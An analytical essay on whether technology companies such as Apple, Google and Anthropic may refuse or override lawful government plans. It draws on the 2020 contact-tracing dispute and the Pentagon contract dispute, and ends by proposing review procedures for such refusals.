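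Governments often invite technology companies in. Stevens and colleagues say that "it takes two to tango", and want researchers to examine the demand as closely as the supply. In this case, though, several governments had not asked for the companies' rule. Sharon quotes a Latvian representative who described talks with the companies as running "into a Silicon Valley-built brick wall", although Latvia still adopted their system.

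### The accountability argument

Chatham House objects that two "unelected, unaccountable" companies imposed a policy on an elected government. Its complaint can be set out like this:

1. Those who make decisions for a whole population should answer to it.
2. Voters can remove ministers but not suppliers.
3. Apple and Google made such a decision.

The companies therefore had no standing to make it.

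Judges and central bankers have a mandate from parliament, which Apple did not have. Voters in many countries cannot remove them, which seems to contradict the first premise, but parliament can change their task, and they usually have to publish reasons for their decisions.

*Digital sovereignty*, an article by Public Digital, a consultancy that advises governments, offers an objection to the second premise: people also select decision-makers when they buy technology. But a purchase is a weak vote, because someone may choose a phone for its camera, and a person who cannot afford one has no say. Public Digital itself thinks the companies decided for commercial reasons, to keep consumers' trust, whereas a government needs to keep citizens' trust.

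Elections are also a slow and imprecise check on governments. Britain's next general election came in July 2024, four years after it dropped the first app. Ministers' obligations between elections probably matter more. Chatham House points out that the British government published its app's source code, explained how it would protect data, and had to answer for failing to carry out a required data protection assessment. Apple and Google published technical specifications, but they had no comparable duty to justify refusing Britain an exemption.

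Latvians cannot vote for the US Congress, which has more power over Apple than their own parliament does. Frost (2024) calls this a deficit of "political voice" and argues that many democracies share it. Frost wants states to cooperate through a legal duty of due diligence, modelled on international environmental law.

The third premise holds for the UK but not everywhere. France kept its own app and accepted the consequences, so Chatham House's conclusion that governments "had no choice but to comply" is too strong.

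Defence secretary Pete Hegseth made the accountability argument against Anthropic, saying that "unelected tech executives" should not determine how the military acts, according to Compact's *Big Tech's War on Democracy*. The podcaster Wiblin lists this among three charges he set out to answer on Anthropic's behalf. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted part of the argument. Compact quotes him as saying that Congress should settle the matter, but "doesn't move fast". A slow legislature is a fair reason for a company to hold its position for a while, but it gives the company no right to keep that position once Congress has decided otherwise.

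### The right to refuse

The simplest defence of the companies is that nobody should have to help with something they think is wrong:

1. A company may decline to build what it reasonably expects to cause serious harm, unless a valid law requires it.
2. Apple and Google reasonably expected centralised tracing to cause such harm in some countries.
3. By refusing, they only withheld their own work.

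So they were entitled to refuse.

Sidhu writes in *When the Algorithm Says No* that a company's refusal on grounds of conscience is the American system "working as designed". The Daily Economy's *Anthropic vs. The Pentagon* supports the first premise with a case in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills because Congress had not authorised it. That precedent protects a company from an official's demand but less so from a statute, which is why the exception in the first premise is important. In 2020 neither Britain nor France had passed a law that required Apple to help.

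A company that everyone depends on has less freedom to refuse service than an ordinary company, as the European Commission made clear when the payment network SWIFT excluded La Poste.

The second premise is open to a charge of hypocrisy. Chatham House finds it ironic that Google, which collects vast amounts of centralised data, refused to let health services use the same design, citing privacy. The Society for Computers and Law also suggests a commercial motive. Apple uses privacy in its marketing, and helping a ministry collect data would have made it harder for Apple to refuse the police later. *The Increasing Influence of Big Tech in Health and Medicine* treats conflicts of interest as a potential ethical problem whenever such companies enter public health. But a company can profit from a well-founded fear, so the motive justifies asking for evidence but does not justify dismissing the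 fear.

Premise 3 fits Anthropic much better than Apple. Anthropic declined to supply a model on certain terms, and the Pentagon bought other models. The British health service had already written its own app and needed Apple to lift a limit on phones that patients had paid for. Apple's refusal is harder to defend because Apple had set the limit and no one else could lift it.

### Refusal as a check on the state

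Someone who doubts that companies have a right to refuse might still welcome the results:

1. Elected governments sometimes abuse lawful powers, and courts and parliaments may not stop them in time.
2. A company can prevent some abuses by refusing to take part.
3. Companies block the right plans often enough to do more good than harm.

If so, some refusals are justified even when the government's plan is lawful.

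Good evidence supports the first premise. The Internet Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) argues that American agencies can legally acquire and analyse so much data that the result may amount to mass surveillance. In Britain, leaked advice suggested that ministers could get the power to identify users of the first app, according to Chatham House.

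British ministers also turned down legal limits on their own power. In *Data Justice and COVID-19* (Taylor, Sharma and colleagues, 2020), the legal scholar Lilian Edwards describes a bill her team drafted that April. It would have banned forcing people to install the app, required personal data to be deleted or anonymised within 28 days, and created a commissioner to oversee the rules. A parliamentary committee drafted its own version, and Pelican Crossing (2020) reports that the committee also wanted an independent oversight body. The government opposed any new law. Apple and Google's rule gave the British some of the protection their government would not put into law. Australia and Italy passed specific safeguards, so they didn't need a company to provide them.

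The second premise depends on whether the government can use another provider. Tech Policy Press' *The Anthropic-Pentagon Standoff and the Limits of Corporate Ethics* notes that the contract opportunity moved to OpenAI. A refusal is an effective check only if the company is hard to replace, which is also when the accountability argument against refusing is strongest.

The third premise is the hardest to defend. The Society for Computers and Law argues that Apple and Google follow rules set by authoritarian governments but impose their own on democratic ones. Both companies, for example, showed Crimea as part of Russia on their maps despite an international outcry. The removals of HKmap.live and Navalny's voting app fit the same pattern. The society concedes that the companies' dominance benefited British citizens in the contact-tracing dispute. But the companies mainly restrain governments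 that already face courts and a free press, rather than the authoritarian governments whose citizens most need that protection.

### One rule for every country

The companies' defenders can also say that a product sold everywhere needs a rule that is safe everywhere:

1. Apple and Google sell phones under both good and bad governments.
2. They cannot reliably judge which governments to trust.
3. They therefore need one rule that is safe under the worst government.

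On this view the rule is justified even in a country that would have behaved well.

Techdirt argues that global companies need policies "robust to the worst civil liberties environments". Apple and Google were understandably reluctant to decide which governments deserved an exemption, since a phone company would be a poor judge of human rights records.

But the conclusion does not follow from the first two premises alone, because a strict rule also has costs. Suppose a company sells phones in 100 countries, of which 80 would use a central database properly and 20 would abuse it. A ban protects people in the 20 and deprives people in the 80 of a better app. If the countries are of equal size, the ban does more good than harm only if

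20 × harm prevented per country > 80 × benefit lost per country

The harm in each abusive country must therefore be more than four times the benefit lost in each well-behaved one. Arrests of dissidents might easily meet that test if the alternative app were only slightly better, but in a deadly epidemic the lost benefit might be lives too.

The second premise is also open to doubt, because Apple already varies its rules by place, charging different commissions in the EU and checking ages in Texas. The companies could reply that access to data is different, since every government can demand a function once it exists. The legal scholar Michael Veale, another contributor to the book by Taylor and colleagues, gives this reply some support. He suggests that the companies limited their own ability to give in by building the restriction into the phone's code. A secure update to the operating system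 takes time, so a government could not get the restriction lifted with one threatening phone call.

A company could instead publish conditions for an exemption, such as a deletion law and an independent regulator, and exempt any country that met them. This would preserve much of the protection while burdening well-run countries less. Someone would still have to judge whether a country's regulator was independent in practice, and an outside body would do that better than Apple.

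A strict rule also did not guarantee public trust. Bambauer and Ray (2020) recount that an Ohio lawmaker warned of "armies of agents" trained on Apple and Google's technology, although the system was designed to reveal as little as possible.

### Veale's argument about infrastructure

As a designer of the decentralised DP-3T system, Veale might have been expected to welcome the outcome. He thinks privacy researchers were right to be wary of it:

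1. A system can keep personal data confidential and still give its maker power over people.
2. Whoever controls a phone's code decides which systems can run on it.
3. Users and governments have little control over that code.

The problem would therefore remain if the privacy protections were perfect.

To illustrate the first premise, he cites Google's experiments in its Chrome browser with personalising what people see while keeping most or all of their data on their own devices. This would keep the data confidential, but companies could still use the results to influence people much as they do now. Sharon makes the related point that good privacy protection may even make it easier for a company to enter a new field, because critics have less to object to.

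The third premise describes a situation that governments could change. Veale criticizes ministers who complained about Apple without trying to legislate: "Sovereignty was mourned before any of its traditional tools were even reached for." In his view, ministers who treated the companies like foreign states only strengthened that impression. This criticism is fair for the long run, but a law would have taken longer than the few weeks France had.

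Veale also sees a danger in his own remedy. If governments could force changes to the code on phones, some might demand the removal of end-to-end encryption, which keeps messages secret from everyone except sender and recipient. The problem is then how to limit both the company's control and the state's.

Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* approaches the Pentagon dispute through the war with Iran, in which it says the stronger side decides who is right. That often predicts who will prevail, but as a justification it would support Apple against Britain as much as the Pentagon against Anthropic.

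### Four test cases

Suppose a deadly virus reaches a democratic country where every phone runs one company's operating system. The health ministry has a lawful plan for an app that matches contacts on its own server. The company responds with a new rule that allows only matching on phones. Each of the following cases changes one fact:

- **A more private design:** the ministry wants matching on phones, and the company allows only a central server.
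- **An authoritarian government:** the ministry serves a ruler who jails opponents and holds no real elections.
- **Ten suppliers:** people can install any of ten equally good operating systems on their phones overnight, free of charge, and some of the ten allow the ministry's design.
- **An old rule:** the company announced its rule, in full, five years before the virus appeared.

| Argument | More private design | Authoritarian government | Ten suppliers | Old rule |
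| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate spheres | Company still oversteps | Neither side has proper authority | Company no longer decides | Company still oversteps |
| Accountability | Objection unchanged | Ministers are unaccountable too | Objection mostly disappears | Objection weaker |
| Right to refuse | Weak, as harm is hard to show | Strong | Strong | Somewhat stronger |
| Check on the state | Fails | Strongest, if the company holds firm | Fails, as the ministry switches | More credible |
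| One worldwide rule | Fails | Applies directly | Protects few people | Stronger |
| Control of infrastructure | Concern unchanged | Concern about both sides | Concern mostly disappears | Concern unchanged |

In the case of the more private design, the company has the same power that Apple had in 2020. Anyone who sided with Apple then because its rule protected privacy, but would object to the company in this case, approved of Apple's decision without accepting its authority to make it.

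The two arguments against the company are much weaker under the authoritarian ruler, because the ministry has no democratic mandate. The company has no mandate either, and its refusal is justified because it protects people. That justification would not apply if the company blocked an app that saved lives and endangered nobody.

Competition is the most important factor in making a refusal acceptable, because the company can follow its conscience while the ministry gets its app from another supplier. But if ten suppliers all had the same rule, the ministry would be no better off than with one. Assessing competition therefore requires checking whether suppliers' terms differ as well as counting the suppliers.

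An old rule is fairer because the company cannot have written it to defeat this ministry, and because parliament has had five years to object. In the real dispute, Apple's limit on Bluetooth was already years old in 2020, but its condition for lifting the limit was new that April, so no ministry could have planned for it.

Britain's position in 2020 was close to the original story. Two companies that its elected government could not replace imposed a new condition on a lawful plan. The companies' best defence is that ministers had refused to put safeguards into law. That makes the companies' refusal understandable, but it would have been easier to accept if they had offered to exempt any country that passed such a law.

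### Procedures that would make the power more acceptable

A provider can remove some of the objections to its overruling a government, though it cannot make itself an elected body. The old-rule case is a reason to publish rules early and give notice of changes. Doubts about motive are a reason to require explanations. The accountability argument supports appeals, outside review, and a say for the governments a rule affects.

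| Procedure | Main cost | Closest practice now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published rules | People who want to misuse the product learn where the limits are | Common, though broad wording leaves providers wide discretion |
| Reasons | Explanations can reveal security methods | Apple and Google have promised the CMA that they will explain app rejections |
| Notice | A harmful use may continue in the meantime | Google Cloud gives 24 hours for some breaches, and AWS promises none |
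| Appeal | Staff time and delay | Apple and Google hear appeals against their own decisions |
| Outside review | The provider gives up the last word | Courts and, under some contracts, arbitrators |
| Consultation | Slower rules, and large countries may dominate | Informal talks |

No large provider's standard terms include all six procedures. Providers come closest to meeting the requirement to publish rules, but even a published rule can be too vague for customers to predict how it will be applied, as Microsoft's was for the Israeli intelligence unit. Providers also give reasons inconsistently, especially when an AI company's filter blocks a request.

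Consultation has worked at least once. In *Governing digital crisis responses*, an interviewee from the German side recalls that talks with Apple and Google led both companies to make improvements. By then Germany had accepted the companies' basic design, and the talks covered technical matters such as measuring distance. Consultation before the companies fixed that design would have been more useful but slower. *Where Technology Leads, the Problems Follow* observes that technology companies value speed and experimentation, which are in some tension with the careful reflection and broad participation that democratic policy needs.

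**Outside review** would change the most, because it is the only one of the six that takes the final decision away from the provider. Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts, is a partial model. Stevens and colleagues summarise an argument that the board brings legal values into a technology company, a "counter-transgression" in the opposite direction from the one Sharon fears. However, the board is not fully independent, because the company created it, and it does not hear disputes between ministries and phone makers.

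The money would be trivial. If an outside reviewer spent four hours, at $100 an hour, on each of the 18,412 appeals against app removals that Apple received in 2022, the bill would be

18,412 × 4 × $100 ≈ $7.4 million

That is about ten minutes of Apple's sales in 2024, and governments would bring only a tiny fraction of those appeals. Losing cases would matter more to Apple, because a reviewer might order it to open a function it considers dangerous, and Apple would then be responsible for any harm.

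Any review also needs a rule for what happens in the meantime. If a provider wants to suspend a service that people already use, it should normally keep the service running until the reviewer decides, unless there is immediate danger. American procurement rules require something similar of federal suppliers. If a ministry wants a new function, the provider's refusal should stand during the review, because nobody can recall data once a government has collected it. In an epidemic, the reviewer would have to decide within days.

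Authoritarian governments would use these procedures too. If a reviewer asked only whether the provider had followed its own rules, a ruler who jails opponents could win an appeal on a technicality. The reviewer would therefore also need to apply human rights standards, which would lead some governments to reject its authority.

Providers are unlikely to accept all this voluntarily, since each would fear giving its rivals an advantage. Boston Global Forum's *Anthropic vs. the U.S. "Department of War"* proposes a common set of enforceable clauses for every company that sells AI to the government, including records that investigators can check and a review after each incident. Sharon also favors outside control in PublicSpaces' *Thinking beyond privacy*, where she accepts that platforms can be helpful but argues that society must "stay in control over what their role is". A law that imposed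 these procedures would partly answer the accountability argument, because elected representatives would have decided when a company may refuse the government.
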